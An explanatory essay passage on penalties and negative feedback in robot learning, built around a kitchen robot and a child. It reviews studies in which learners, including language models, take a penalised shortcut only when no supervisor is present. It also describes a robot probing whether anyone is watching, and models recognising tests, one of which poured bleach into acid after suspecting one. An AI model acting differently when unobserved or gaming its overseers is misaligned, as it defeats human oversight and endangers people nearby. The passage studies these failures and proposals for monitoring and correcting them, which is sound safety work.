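| Nothing about the parent | 2 − 0.5 × 30 = −13 | Never takes it |
| The parent is present | 2 − 30 = −28 | Goes the long way round |
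| The parent is absent | 2 | Takes the shortcut |

A robot that can detect the parent learns one estimate of the shortcut's value for when the parent is present and another for when the parent is out. A larger penalty changes only the first, so even at a penalty of 3,000, the shortcut is still worth 2 when the parent is out. The robot learns to act differently in an empty kitchen without any plan to deceive, just as it might learn to drive more slowly on a wet floor.

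The robot doesn't have to detect the parent perfectly either. The shortcut raises the robot's average score whenever the chance that the parent is present is below 2/30, or about 6.7%. If the parent is there 10% of the time when the robot's cameras show nobody, the shortcut loses 1 point on average and the robot avoids it. At 5%, it gains half a point. Doubling the penalty to 60 would turn that gain into a loss of 1 point, so a larger penalty does help when the robot is uncertain.

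The robot also has to try the shortcut alone before it can learn that it won't be penalised there. If it shares its estimates across many situations, a few penalties from the parent may make it avoid the shortcut everywhere. In that case, the broad generalisation that made the robot avoid every pan would protect the child.

### The absent supervisor test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this incentive into a small simulated test. A learner moves one cell at a time through a grid no larger than 10 by 10. It loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. The short path crosses a yellow cell, and a longer path goes around it. Each run has a 50% chance of including a supervisor, and the learner's input shows whether one is present. The learner loses 30 points for stepping on the yellow cell, but only if the supervisor is present.

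The designers want the learner to take the long path every time, so they keep a second score, hidden from the learner, that always subtracts 30 for the yellow cell. If the long path takes two extra steps, a learner that uses the shortcut only when alone averages 1 point more per run than one that never uses it, but its hidden score averages 14 points lower.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on the test for a million steps each. A2C adjusts its policy directly with the help of value estimates, and Rainbow extends the deep Q-network. The researchers trained each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the results. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward, but they took the short path when the supervisor was absent and did badly on the hidden score.

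Leike and colleagues deliberately withhold from the learner the score it is judged on. One could object that this makes the test unfair, but they expect real reward functions to be incomplete too, and they want a learner to follow the spirit of its reward. They don't blame either algorithm, since neither was designed to deal with the problem.

This is a toy demonstration. The designers made the supervisor's presence perfectly visible and left the shortcut unpunished when the supervisor was absent, so the result shows that ordinary algorithms will exploit such an opening, but not how often a physical robot would find one. The paper's real-world example is the diesel cars that ran differently during emissions tests because people had programmed them to.

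### What the gap between the scores means

A learner can get a low hidden score without responding to the supervisor. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same test to language models, with the grid drawn in text characters and no explanation of the rules. Without any training on the task, the models tended to take the short path whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4.

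We would expect the gap of about 15 points both from a learner that always crosses the yellow cell and from one that crosses only when alone, because the two scores differ only in unsupervised runs, which make up half of the total. The reward is more informative because a learner that always crosses loses 15 points per run on average, so it can't average more than 35.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on the visible reward. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Since 40 is close to the maximum, this model must have gone round the yellow cell in most supervised runs, and the gap between the two scores suggests that it crossed the cell in nearly all unsupervised ones. We would expect this pattern from a penalty that depends on observation. But the figures are approximate, and Çağatan and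 Zhao stopped the training before the results had stabilised. They themselves emphasise that the models settled on the shortcut too early to discover the safe path.

### When nobody sees the action

In the gridworld, a learner that crosses the yellow cell when nobody is watching receives a 0 and learns from it as if a person had judged the action.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, treat a missing reward as different from a reward of zero. Their simulated robot looks after eight plants. It earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step, it can give up 0.2 points to have someone monitor it. If it doesn't, the reward still counts towards its true score, but the robot doesn't see it. They compare three ways of handling the missing rewards.

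| Treatment of a missing reward | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | To ask for monitoring all the time |
| Leave the step out of training | To ask for monitoring only when watering |
| Predict it from the rewards received | To water the plants without asking for monitoring |

The predictions worked because they were based on the plants, the robot's position and its action, not on whether anyone was monitoring. A kitchen robot with the same design would predict a penalty of 30 for the shortcut even in an empty kitchen, so it would value the shortcut at −28 everywhere. Counting missing rewards as 0 made the plant robot seek monitoring because it could earn points only when monitored. If a robot received only penalties, the same rule would give it a reason to avoid monitoring.

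Reward predictions can be wrong in places where nobody has ever monitored the robot, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that such errors led to undesirable behaviour. Their remedy is to train several reward predictors and improve the policy against the most pessimistic ones. This makes the robot more careful where it lacks feedback, but relying on very pessimistic predictions may make it freeze.

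### Parenting

Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, avoid the false zero in another way. Their learner doesn't receive a reward for each step. It learns from a supervisor, whom they call the parent, as follows:

1. In unfamiliar surroundings, the learner pauses and proposes two actions. The parent chooses one, accepts either or rejects both.
2. In familiar surroundings, the learner sometimes records clips of its behaviour. The parent later compares two clips that begin in the same situation.
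3. The program adjusts the policy so that the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the other one.

The probability of pausing is 0.5ᶠ, where f is the number of questions the learner has already asked in similar surroundings. It always asks the first time, then half the time, then a quarter of the time. For each comparison, training increases

π(preferred action) / [π(preferred action) + π(other action)]

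where π is the probability that the policy gives to an action. If the parent sees neither the action nor a recording of it, there is no comparison and the policy stays as it was. The learner therefore never gets evidence that the yellow cell is free when it is alone.

Frye and Feige tested this in the absent supervisor grid. They trained the learner to find short routes through mazes, then taught it with 50 questions while the supervisor was present. In 100 trials without the supervisor, the learner never chose to enter the yellow cell. It took the best route in 96 trials and ran into a wall in the other four.

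Their test was milder than the original. The penalty for the yellow cell was 10 points instead of 30, and the "parent" was a program that always gave correct answers. A human parent would make mistakes and miss things.

In the four failures, the learner gained nothing by running into a wall. But it had learned from the parent only when markers on the grid showed that the supervisor was present. When the markers disappeared, its neural network received an unfamiliar input, and the parent's feedback had not determined how it should respond. Engineers call such a change in conditions distributional shift. Giving no signal for unobserved actions removes the incentive to misbehave alone, but the robot still has to generalise from supervised situations to unsupervised ones.

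This may be harder in a real kitchen, where the parent's departure changes more than a few markers. The lights may be off, the door closed and the radio silent. Robot policies can rely on such details. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental cues that may coincide with successful actions in the training data. If the robot has learned to wait for the child only in a bright kitchen, it might not wait in a dark one. More practice in the bright kitchen would not fix this, so the parent would have to supervise it in the dark as well, or from another room through a camera.

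### Hiding the supervisor

If the robot can't detect the parent, the shortcut is worth −13 again, and the robot goes the long way round even when it is alone. The parent doesn't need to be there for half the runs, because with a saving of 2 and a penalty of 30, unpredictable checks on more than one run in 15 are enough. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this purpose and compare them to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates can never rule out that a guard is watching.

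It is hard to hide a person from a robot with cameras and microphones. Footsteps or the time of day could reveal the parent, and so could the parent's own reactions. Suppose the parent is either there for the whole run or away for all of it, and always takes off 1 point when the robot leaves a drawer open. A robot that remembers its last few steps can open the drawer first. If it loses the point, it goes the long way round. If nothing happens, it takes the shortcut and gains 2. On average, it earns

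0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

points per run, compared with 0 for always behaving well. It can learn this without ever seeing the parent. Checks that begin partway through a run would make the trick less reliable.

A robot also needs to see people to avoid burning them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on the visual shortcuts that robot policies learn, warns that permanently removing an input also removes information that other tasks may need. If a designer blurred faces so that the robot couldn't tell where the parent was looking, the robot would also be less likely to notice that the child hadn't seen it coming.

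Leike and colleagues suggest another option, which is to let the robot detect the supervisor but penalise it for acting on that information. The penalty would be proportional to the mutual information between the robot's actions and the supervisor's presence, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses a measure of this kind to train learners to hide their goals. For a supervisor, in a given situation s, it becomes

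I = the average over w of { the sum over actions of π(a | s, w) × log₂[π(a | s, w) / π̄(a | s)] }

Here w is whether the supervisor is present, π(a | s, w) is the probability of action a in that case, and π̄(a | s) is its average probability over both cases. If the robot always takes the shortcut when alone and never under supervision, each route has an average probability of 0.5, and the formula gives log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If the robot acts the same way in both cases, the formula gives 0. Taking the shortcut only when alone earns the kitchen robot 1 point per run on average, so a penalty of 3 points per bit would more than cancel the gain.

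But a robot can behave consistently and still behave badly. If the parent's penalty were only 3 points, a robot that ignored the parent's presence would average 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points by taking the shortcut. It would pass close to the child every time, and its penalty for mutual information would be zero.

### Reviewing recordings later

A parent can use recordings to penalise what the robot did while the parent was out. The program can subtract the 30 points from the stored step in which the robot took the shortcut, so the penalty is not discounted for the delay.

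The parent doesn't have to watch every run. If the program scores unreviewed runs as 0, reviewing more than one run in 15 at random makes the shortcut a losing choice, provided the parent spots it every time. For a robot that works eight hours a day, that is about 32 minutes of video. A parent who notices only half of the shortcuts would have to watch about 64 minutes. If the program instead leaves unreviewed runs out of training, there is no such threshold, because every shortcut in the training data that the parent spots carries the full penalty. Reviewing fewer runs then mainly slows learning.

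The selection of footage has to be unpredictable. If the parent only reviews the mornings, or a small light comes on when the camera is recording, the robot can learn to use that as a cue. A fixed camera misses the hallway, and a camera on the robot may not show how close the pan's handle came to the child. Short clips can also leave out an action's consequences. Frye and Feige began with clips of a single action and, in a harder task, gradually lengthened them so that the parent could judge an action by what followed.

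Reviewing video afterward can't prevent an injury, because the child may already be burned by the time the parent watches it. Delayed feedback is therefore better suited to practice with a cold pan, or to a robot with a separate emergency stop.

### Testing with and without an observer

To check whether an observer changes a robot's behaviour, researchers can run paired tests. They start the robot repeatedly from the same conditions, with and without a visible observer, and compare what it does. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a formal condition for a policy that ignores irrelevant cues:

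P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

In the kitchen, u would be everything that should affect the robot's action, such as the pan and the child, and v would be whether the parent is watching. If the condition holds, the robot takes each action a with the same probability whether or not the parent is watching.

A person in the room is also an obstacle, so the robot may have a good reason to slow down that is unrelated to penalties. Researchers could separate the two effects with a third condition, in which the same person stands in the same place but faces away and cannot give feedback. They also need to measure what the robot does when it is alone, using equipment it cannot detect.

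Detecting a small difference between supervised and unsupervised behavior takes many runs. If the robot passes too close to the child in 5% of supervised runs and 15% of unsupervised ones, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 140 runs in each condition, by a standard calculation. Doing that many runs is easy in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

Two simulated runs with the same task, random seed and episode number can start from different states, though researchers often assume they don't. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Islam, 2026) examines this problem in tests of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. When several simulations run side by side and restart automatically, a run that ends early can change which starting states come next. In one comparison, one controller faced starting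 states 20, 5, 22 and 7 where the other faced 4, 5, 6 and 7. A robot that takes shortcuts when it is alone will finish sooner, so it could cause this kind of mismatch. Islam used stand-in controllers and did not complete a test with a real model, so the study shows how the error arises but not how common it is. Islam recommends checking the starting states before comparing results.

A real difference in how a robot behaves when watched can be appropriate. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) describes a robot tutor that adapts how it gives criticism when a bystander is present, much as a considerate teacher would. The study also shows why researchers should measure a robot's behaviour rather than rely on people's impressions. Of the 20 participants whose tutor adapted, 15 reported a change in how it gave feedback, but so did 9 of the 20 whose tutor did not adapt. The bystander arrived just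 as the tutor gave its first critical feedback, which may explain why people in the second group reported a change. A paired test should therefore vary only whether an observer is present.

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of this kind on a physical robot trained with penalties. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that language models often recognise tests, and more often in traditional evaluations than in ordinary use, but this does not show that robots do the same.

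The closest recent evidence comes from language models that control a simulated robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models that process images and text eleven tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as clearing away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each hazardous one. Where its reasoning was visible, the model still appeared to suspect a test in 19% of hazardous episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step.

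The three models that anyone can download and run behaved more safely in episodes where they suspected a test. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of those episodes and 39% of the others. But Alt found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the same model suspected a simulated test, guessed that the test called for pouring bleach into acid, and did so. Alt did not vary whether anyone was watching, and did not train the models with penalties. Obvious hazards may also have made a model both more suspicious and more careful, in which case suspicion would not explain the difference.

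## Using negative feedback without teaching mere avoidance

Despite these failures, designers and supervisors have good reasons to keep using negative feedback. Saying "no" or pressing a button takes almost no effort, and it takes less skill than correcting the robot. For example, a parent who couldn't steer a robot arm around a child can still see that the pan it's holding is too close.

Negative feedback works better if the robot also gets some of the information that a "no" leaves out. One way to judge a method is to ask what the robot would do in a situation nobody has given feedback on. Suppose the kitchen robot, after its lessons with the hot pan and the child, has to carry a mug of boiling tea past a grandfather asleep in a chair. The parent wants it to keep the mug well away from him and still deliver the tea.

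### When penalties speed up learning and when they slow it down

Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, describe two earlier cases in which punishment helped. Tamosiunaite and colleagues taught a robot to reach by rewarding it for getting closer to a target. When they added a penalty for pushing a joint to its limit, the robot learned faster, and its success depended less on the exact training settings. A further penalty for moving away from the target had no effect. Balkenius and Winberg gave a maze learner a separate module that stored each punished action together with the arrangement of nearby obstacles. The module suppressed those actions only in the same surroundings, and the learner needed fewer steps to solve the maze.

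Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result in their own experiment. They simulated one arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with shoulder and elbow joints. The arm received a reward for bringing its hand within 10 mm of a target. Forcing a joint to its limit could damage a real robot, so a warning signal came on in the outer 10% of each joint's range and was strongest at the limit. The researchers compared an arm that learned from the reward alone with arms that also received the warning as a penalty, as an extra input to the neural network, or as both. They tuned the training settings separately for each version.

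| Use of the warning signal | Total error during training, compared with reward alone | Total warning signal during training, compared with reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 44% higher | 50% higher |
| Extra input | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Penalty and extra input | 19% higher | 27% higher |

The penalised arm therefore risked more damage during training than an arm with no penalty. After training, the arm with only the extra input received 36% less of the warning signal than the penalised arm. *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, tested four ways of increasing the penalty as a joint neared its limit. The penalty slowed learning again.

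Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from adding reward and penalty into one number. A reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no penalty, so the total doesn't distinguish the two cases. Their algorithm may also have contributed, because it adjusted the policy only after actions that turned out better than expected. A penalty could therefore lower the value estimates but could not directly push the policy away from an action. The result comes from a simulated arm with two joints, and it shows that penalties can backfire, not that they usually do.

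The kitchen robot could also have an input such as the distance between the hot object it is holding and the nearest person. This input would work for the tea and the grandfather as well as for the pan and the child, but it wouldn't by itself teach the robot to keep its distance. An arm may learn to stay clear of its joint limits because they can get in the way of reaching, but passing close to a sleeping grandfather doesn't slow down a delivery unless the robot bumps into him.

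### Setting a limit on harm

A designer who uses an ordinary penalty has to guess its size. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead decides how much harm is acceptable. The robot looks for the policy with the highest task return among those whose expected harm stays within the limit:

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

R(π) is the expected task return of policy π, C(π) is its expected harm and d is the limit. Many training programs turn this into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

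L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × [C(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of harm. The program changes the policy to raise this score, and regularly updates the price as well:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × [C(π) − d])

Here α sets the size of the update. The penalty weight rises while the robot causes more harm than the limit allows and falls while it causes less, but never below 0.

The designer of the earlier robot, which earns 10 points for success and loses 1 for moving, might accept a crash in 5% of its opportunities. A skilled robot that crashes in 10% of its attempts averages 8 points per attempt before any crash penalty. It can meet the limit by attempting the task half of the time, for an average of 4 points per opportunity. The crash penalty that corresponds to this limit is 80, the same penalty at which trying and standing still scored equally, but the designer has to choose only the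 crash rate.

An adjustable penalty can also get a robot that has stopped moving to try again. Suppose a novice crashes in 60% of its attempts and the penalty starts at 20. An attempt then loses 9 points on average, so the robot stands still. It causes no crashes, and with α at 10, each update lowers the penalty by 0.5. After 30 updates the penalty is 5, and once it drops below that, trying scores better than standing still. With a fixed penalty of 20, standing still would have kept scoring better. The robot still has to explore enough to discover the change, and it will crash while it practises, because the limit on crashes applies to the policy that training is meant to reach, not to every moment of training.

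A robot that stands still satisfies any limit on crashes. Standing still is the best policy only if no other policy within the limit earns more, but the best alternative may earn only slightly more. With a 5% limit, for example, the novice can attempt the task once in every 12 opportunities, which earns it an average of 0.25 points per opportunity.

*SafeVLA* (2025) applies constrained learning to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot commands. The paper reports a much lower total cost of safety violations in simulated homes, without a loss of task success. Such results cover only the hazards that the researchers defined as costs.

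A limit does not give the robot a reason either. If C counts how often a hot pan comes within half a metre of the child, the robot could carry a mug of tea right past a grandfather's face without getting any closer to the limit. A broader definition of harm would protect him, but only because the designer had thought of cases like his.

### Showing a better action

Suppose a robot can choose among 64 actions. If someone rejects its choice, 63 are left. If someone shows it the right one, none of the others needs testing. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, compared kinds of feedback in this setting. They simulated a small car that had to follow a path through a house, and at each step it chose one of 64 short stretches of driving. The teachers were programs with preferences of their own, such as keeping away from doors or stairs. They gave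 one of three kinds of feedback:

- In action feedback, the teacher picks the best of the 64 actions.
- In preference feedback, the teacher compares the car's choice with a random alternative and picks the better one.
- In semantic feedback, the teacher gives a rough instruction such as "avoid doors".

The program converts each piece of feedback into a loss for every action. With action feedback, the teacher's choice gets a loss of 0 and every other action gets 100. With the feedback "avoid doors", every action that stays further from doors than the car's own choice gets 0, and the rest get 100. The car then adjusts the weights it gives to distances from doors, stairs, chairs and the path, so that low-loss actions score higher.

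Action feedback needed the fewest corrections in all three houses, and neither of the other two feedback types was consistently better. Results also depended on how strict the teacher was, because teachers corrected the car only when its choice fell short of the best one by more than a threshold. In the house where the car should have avoided stairs and chairs, a car with a tolerant teacher followed the path and ignored both. A stricter teacher got closer to the intended behaviour but had to make more corrections. So a tolerant teacher can fail to teach the full behaviour even if every correction shows the best action.

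Human teachers make mistakes that these programs did not. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) had 12 people train a simulated robot arm with a gamepad. Each robot started with ten demonstrations and then practised for 100 runs under supervision. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Feedback after the ten demonstrations | Close microwave | Push button | Lift saucepan lid | Unplug charger |
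|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Good or bad marks only | 81 | 41 | 42 | 32 |
| Corrections, and the robot copies only those | 74 | 80 | 71 | 66 |
| Corrections, and the robot copies the whole run | 88 | 92 | 80 | 81 |
| Corrections, and people can mark steps as bad | 92 | 94 | 91 | 90 |

Marks alone gave an average success rate of 49%, compared with 92% for corrections and marks together. In this study, the program discarded the steps marked "bad" and the robot copied the rest, so a bad mark was not a penalty. The results therefore show how much it helps to supply a better action as well as a mark, but they don't show how well a robot would have done if bad marks had lowered its score.

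Chisari and colleagues also show a way to give negative feedback without giving the robot anything to escape. When participants could not correct a problem, for example because an object had ended up out of reach, they marked the robot's steps as bad. Less skilled teachers benefited most from being able to do this. On a physical arm, the method combining marks with corrections succeeded in 78% to 98% of trials on four tasks, after no more than 41 minutes of training per task. Chisari and colleagues did not test marks alone on the arm because that version had performed too poorly in simulation to be safe.

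In the kitchen, the parent could take the controls, hold the pan still until the child has moved, and then let the robot carry on. The robot would then have examples of both waiting and finishing the job, which a "no" doesn't provide. RIFT gets similar information from its prior policy. But with the tea, a robot that copies the parent may stop and wait for the sleeping grandfather to move. The parent would want it to go around him, which nobody has shown it how to do.

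### Learning from the moments without a correction

Supervisors correct only part of what a robot does, and *MILE* also learns from the rest. Its model assumes that people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do, and take over if the difference is worth the effort. If the person expects the robot to take action a′, the model is

chance of takeover = the average of Φ(log[π(person)(a) / π(person)(a′)] − c)

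π(person)(a) is the probability that the person would choose action a, and the average covers all the actions they might choose, weighted by those probabilities. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Here Φ is a standard statistical function that turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0 and about 98% for 2.

Suppose that c is 2 and that, with the child ahead, the parent would wait with probability 80%, creep past with probability 15% and rush past with probability 5%.

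| What the parent expects from the robot | Chance of takeover | Chance that the parent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rush past | 65% | 35% |
| Creep past | 30% | 70% |
| Wait | 2% | 98% |

If the parent was equally likely beforehand to expect the robot to wait or to rush, then a parent who does nothing is nearly three times as likely to have expected it to wait. The robot can use this as weak evidence about what the parent would do. *MILE* trains one neural network to act as the person would and another to predict what the person expects the robot to do. It adjusts both to fit the record of when the person took over and when they didn't.

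A physical arm used the method to learn to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its starting policy, trained to imitate 120 demonstrations, could not do the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while methods that imitated the corrections improved little. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

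The simulated tests of *MILE* are less convincing because the simulated supervisors decided when to intervene using the same model that the robot used to interpret their interventions. The model also considers only the current situation, whereas real people often let a robot continue to see whether it recovers, and the participants in *Q-OIL* reacted to a lack of progress over several steps.

### When the correction comes late

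A late correction can teach the wrong lesson, like the safety driver's last-moment braking. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid that imitated corrections from a trained policy. With the same amount of data, the humanoid scored 4,165 when corrections came early, 3,714 when the delay was average and 3,343 when they came late.

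They developed a method that uses the delay as information:

1. After a takeover, the person grades how late it was. A 1 means a minor mistake, a 2 means a crash was due within about ten steps, a 3 means the last moment, and a 4 means it was too late.
2. The program compares stretches of driving. It assumes that a stretch that led to a takeover contained more error than a stretch that did not, provided the person tolerated no more error during the quiet stretch.
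3. A neural network learns a cost for each action that fits these comparisons.
4. The policy copies the person wherever there is a correction to copy. Everywhere else, it looks for actions with a low estimated cost.

In the third step, the probability that stretch i is worse than stretch j is

P(i worse than j) = e^(cost of i) / [e^(cost of i) + e^(cost of j)]

where the cost of a stretch is the sum of its estimated action costs. If these are 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. Training raises or lowers the costs until the takeovers come out as likely. The program therefore doesn't have to blame the last action before the takeover. It can find out which earlier actions tend to occur in stretches that go wrong.

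People supervised the training in three simulated driving tasks. The comparison method, HG-DAgger, only copies the corrections. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Runs ended early, new method | Runs ended early, HG-DAgger | Progress, new method | Progress, HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 928 units of distance | 510 units of distance |
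| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 72% completed | 61% completed |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 51% completed | 52% completed |

The car did not become safer by stopping. On the highway, it travelled 82% further than with HG-DAgger, at an average speed only about 5% lower. With an earlier method, which treats driving as good unless a takeover soon follows, every highway run ended early. We would expect this if supervisors often take over late, because the method would then treat some dangerous driving as good.

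The learned costs need a reference point, so Zhu and colleagues also added random errors to the person's own actions and trained the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the error. Without this training, 99% of highway runs ended early. Imprecise grades raised the share of runs that ended early from 34% to 58%. None of the tests used a physical robot.

Suppose the parent was looking at a phone and stopped the kitchen robot only when the pan was beside the child's head. The program takes a grade of 3 to mean that the mistake probably happened earlier, perhaps when the robot set off while the child was walking towards it. The robot could then learn to delay its start, which is closer to what the parent wants than learning to brake at the last moment. Whether it would also be careful with the tea depends on how similarly its neural network represents the mug and the pan.

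### Inferring the purpose of a signal

The tea is a problem for all of these methods because the robot has learned what to do about the pan without learning what the "no" was for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to infer this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward function that a designer has written as evidence about what the designer really wants:

P(true reward, given the written one) ∝ P(true reward) × P(written reward, given the true one and the training environment)

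The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is high if a robot that follows the written reward would do well by the true reward in the environment the designer had in mind. The written reward is therefore good evidence about the true reward only for things that occur in that environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a simple simulated grid and a designer who had thought about grass and dirt but not about lava. Their robot remained unsure whether lava was harmful, and it went around the lava because it planned cautiously.

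The same reasoning could apply to a spoken "no". Suppose the kitchen robot has only ever carried hot pans, and only the child has ever been in its way. Three purposes would explain every "no" so far, and the robot considers two likely and the third far-fetched. Acting against the parent's true purpose loses the robot 20 points, and taking a detour loses it 1.

| Possible purpose | Probability | Tea past the grandfather | Clean spoon past the grandfather |
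|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hot pans away from the child | 49% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Keep hot things away from people | 49% | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Keep everything it carries away from people | 2% | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Carrying the tea straight past the grandfather has an expected loss of 0.51 × 20 = 10.2 points, so the robot takes the detour. For the spoon, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, so it goes straight past. The robot does what the parent wants in both cases, although nobody has corrected it for carrying tea or a spoon.

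This would not work well if the robot were too cautious. A robot that plans for the worst case would count 20 points for the spoon as well and take a detour with everything it carries. If its list of purposes included "never carry anything", it might not move at all. The list also has to contain the right purpose, as it did for the virtual dog that Peng and colleagues trained. For a real kitchen, the designer would need a very long list, and the robot would have to work out how it should have behaved for each purpose on it.

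### Giving the reason in words

A parent can shorten the list by explaining the objection. By saying "No, that's hot and she could bump into it," the parent identifies a property of the pan and a way someone could get hurt. Both also apply to the tea, although the grandfather is less likely to bump into it while he's asleep.

The instruction "avoid doors" in Schmittle and colleagues' experiment is a crude version of such a reason. It needed more corrections than showing the best action did. But the researchers measured each car's progress in the house where it was learning, and a reason should help most in a new house. A car that has learned to keep away from doors could also do so there, whereas one that has copied a left turn may not have learned what the turn was for. The researchers did not test this comparison.

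The instruction worked because the car already measured its distance from doors. If the kitchen robot cannot tell a hot mug from a cold one, hearing that heat is the problem won't help it with the tea. It could also take the words too narrowly and avoid that pan even when it is cold.

Recent robots can take spoken corrections. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) used them to improve a physical robot, but a typical correction, such as "move a little to the left," gives a better action without explaining why it is better. A model trained on large amounts of text may be able to use a full explanation, since that text includes a great deal about hot drinks and burns. It may still fail to act on this information, as models in Alt's tests sometimes did.

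### Applying a rule at run time

A separate program can enforce a rule without changing a robot's policy, so the robot does not have to learn every rule from feedback. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, called TRIP. A large vision-language model, the agent, plans the task and hands the movements over to a trained robot policy. Each time, the agent also writes a short program, the tripwire, that checks the camera images while the policy runs. The tripwire can use a smaller model to locate a person, combine the result with depth measurements and decide whether to stop the robot. If it does, the robot holds still, and the agent receives the reason and decides what to do next.

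The agent also rewrites the tripwire. In one example, the first tripwire stops the robot when a person mopping the floor comes within 0.3 metres. The agent backs the robot out of the way, resumes the task and sets a tripwire for the person's new position. That tripwire stops the robot because of a spot the person has just left, so the agent changes it to trigger when someone is close or reaching in.

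Chen and colleagues tested this in 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person got in the way, moved objects or worked next to the robot. They compared it with a system that had the same agent and tools but no tripwires, so the agent could only look at the scene between actions. A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the task without touching the person. The safety column gives the share of runs without contact in the 150 scenes that at least one of the main methods could solve with nobody there.

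| System | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without tripwires | 31.0% | 61.3% |
| Agent that rewrites its tripwires | 38.7% | 81.3% |
| Agent that keeps its first tripwire | 33.3% | 61.3% |
| Fixed rule: hold still while a person is within 0.6 m | 16.1% | 86.0% |

The fixed rule was the safest, mostly because the robot stood still. In 113 of the scenes, the person worked within 0.9 metres of the robot's usual route, so the distance rule often left the robot waiting for someone who had no reason to leave. No penalty was involved, as with the planners that froze in crowds.

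While a physical robot arm tried to hang up a mug or a towel, one of the researchers blocked the arm or moved the object. TRIP succeeded in 25 of 40 trials, compared with 5 of 40 without tripwires and 1 of 40 for the policy alone. A check took 0.24 seconds on average, while the agent needed 4.3 seconds to decide on its next step, so the robot can stop much sooner if it doesn't wait for the agent. Even so, a child running at 2 metres per second covers about half a metre during a check. In the simulation, the robot still touched the person in almost one run in five.

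For the kitchen robot, the agent could write a tripwire that stops the arm if anyone comes within a metre of the hot pan. For the tea, it could write one that fires only if the sleeping grandfather stirs, and steer the robot around his chair. The agent has to recognise the danger in advance, because a tripwire written to detect people won't fire when a dog runs under the robot's wheels.

As long as the stops stay out of its training data, the policy learns nothing from them. If someone switches the tripwires off, the robot will carry the pan past the child as it did before, but it also won't have learned from the stops to avoid the parent or to behave differently when alone. If a designer later trains the policy on these runs and records every stop as the end of a run, the robot can learn to avoid the stops, just as the simulated lander did.
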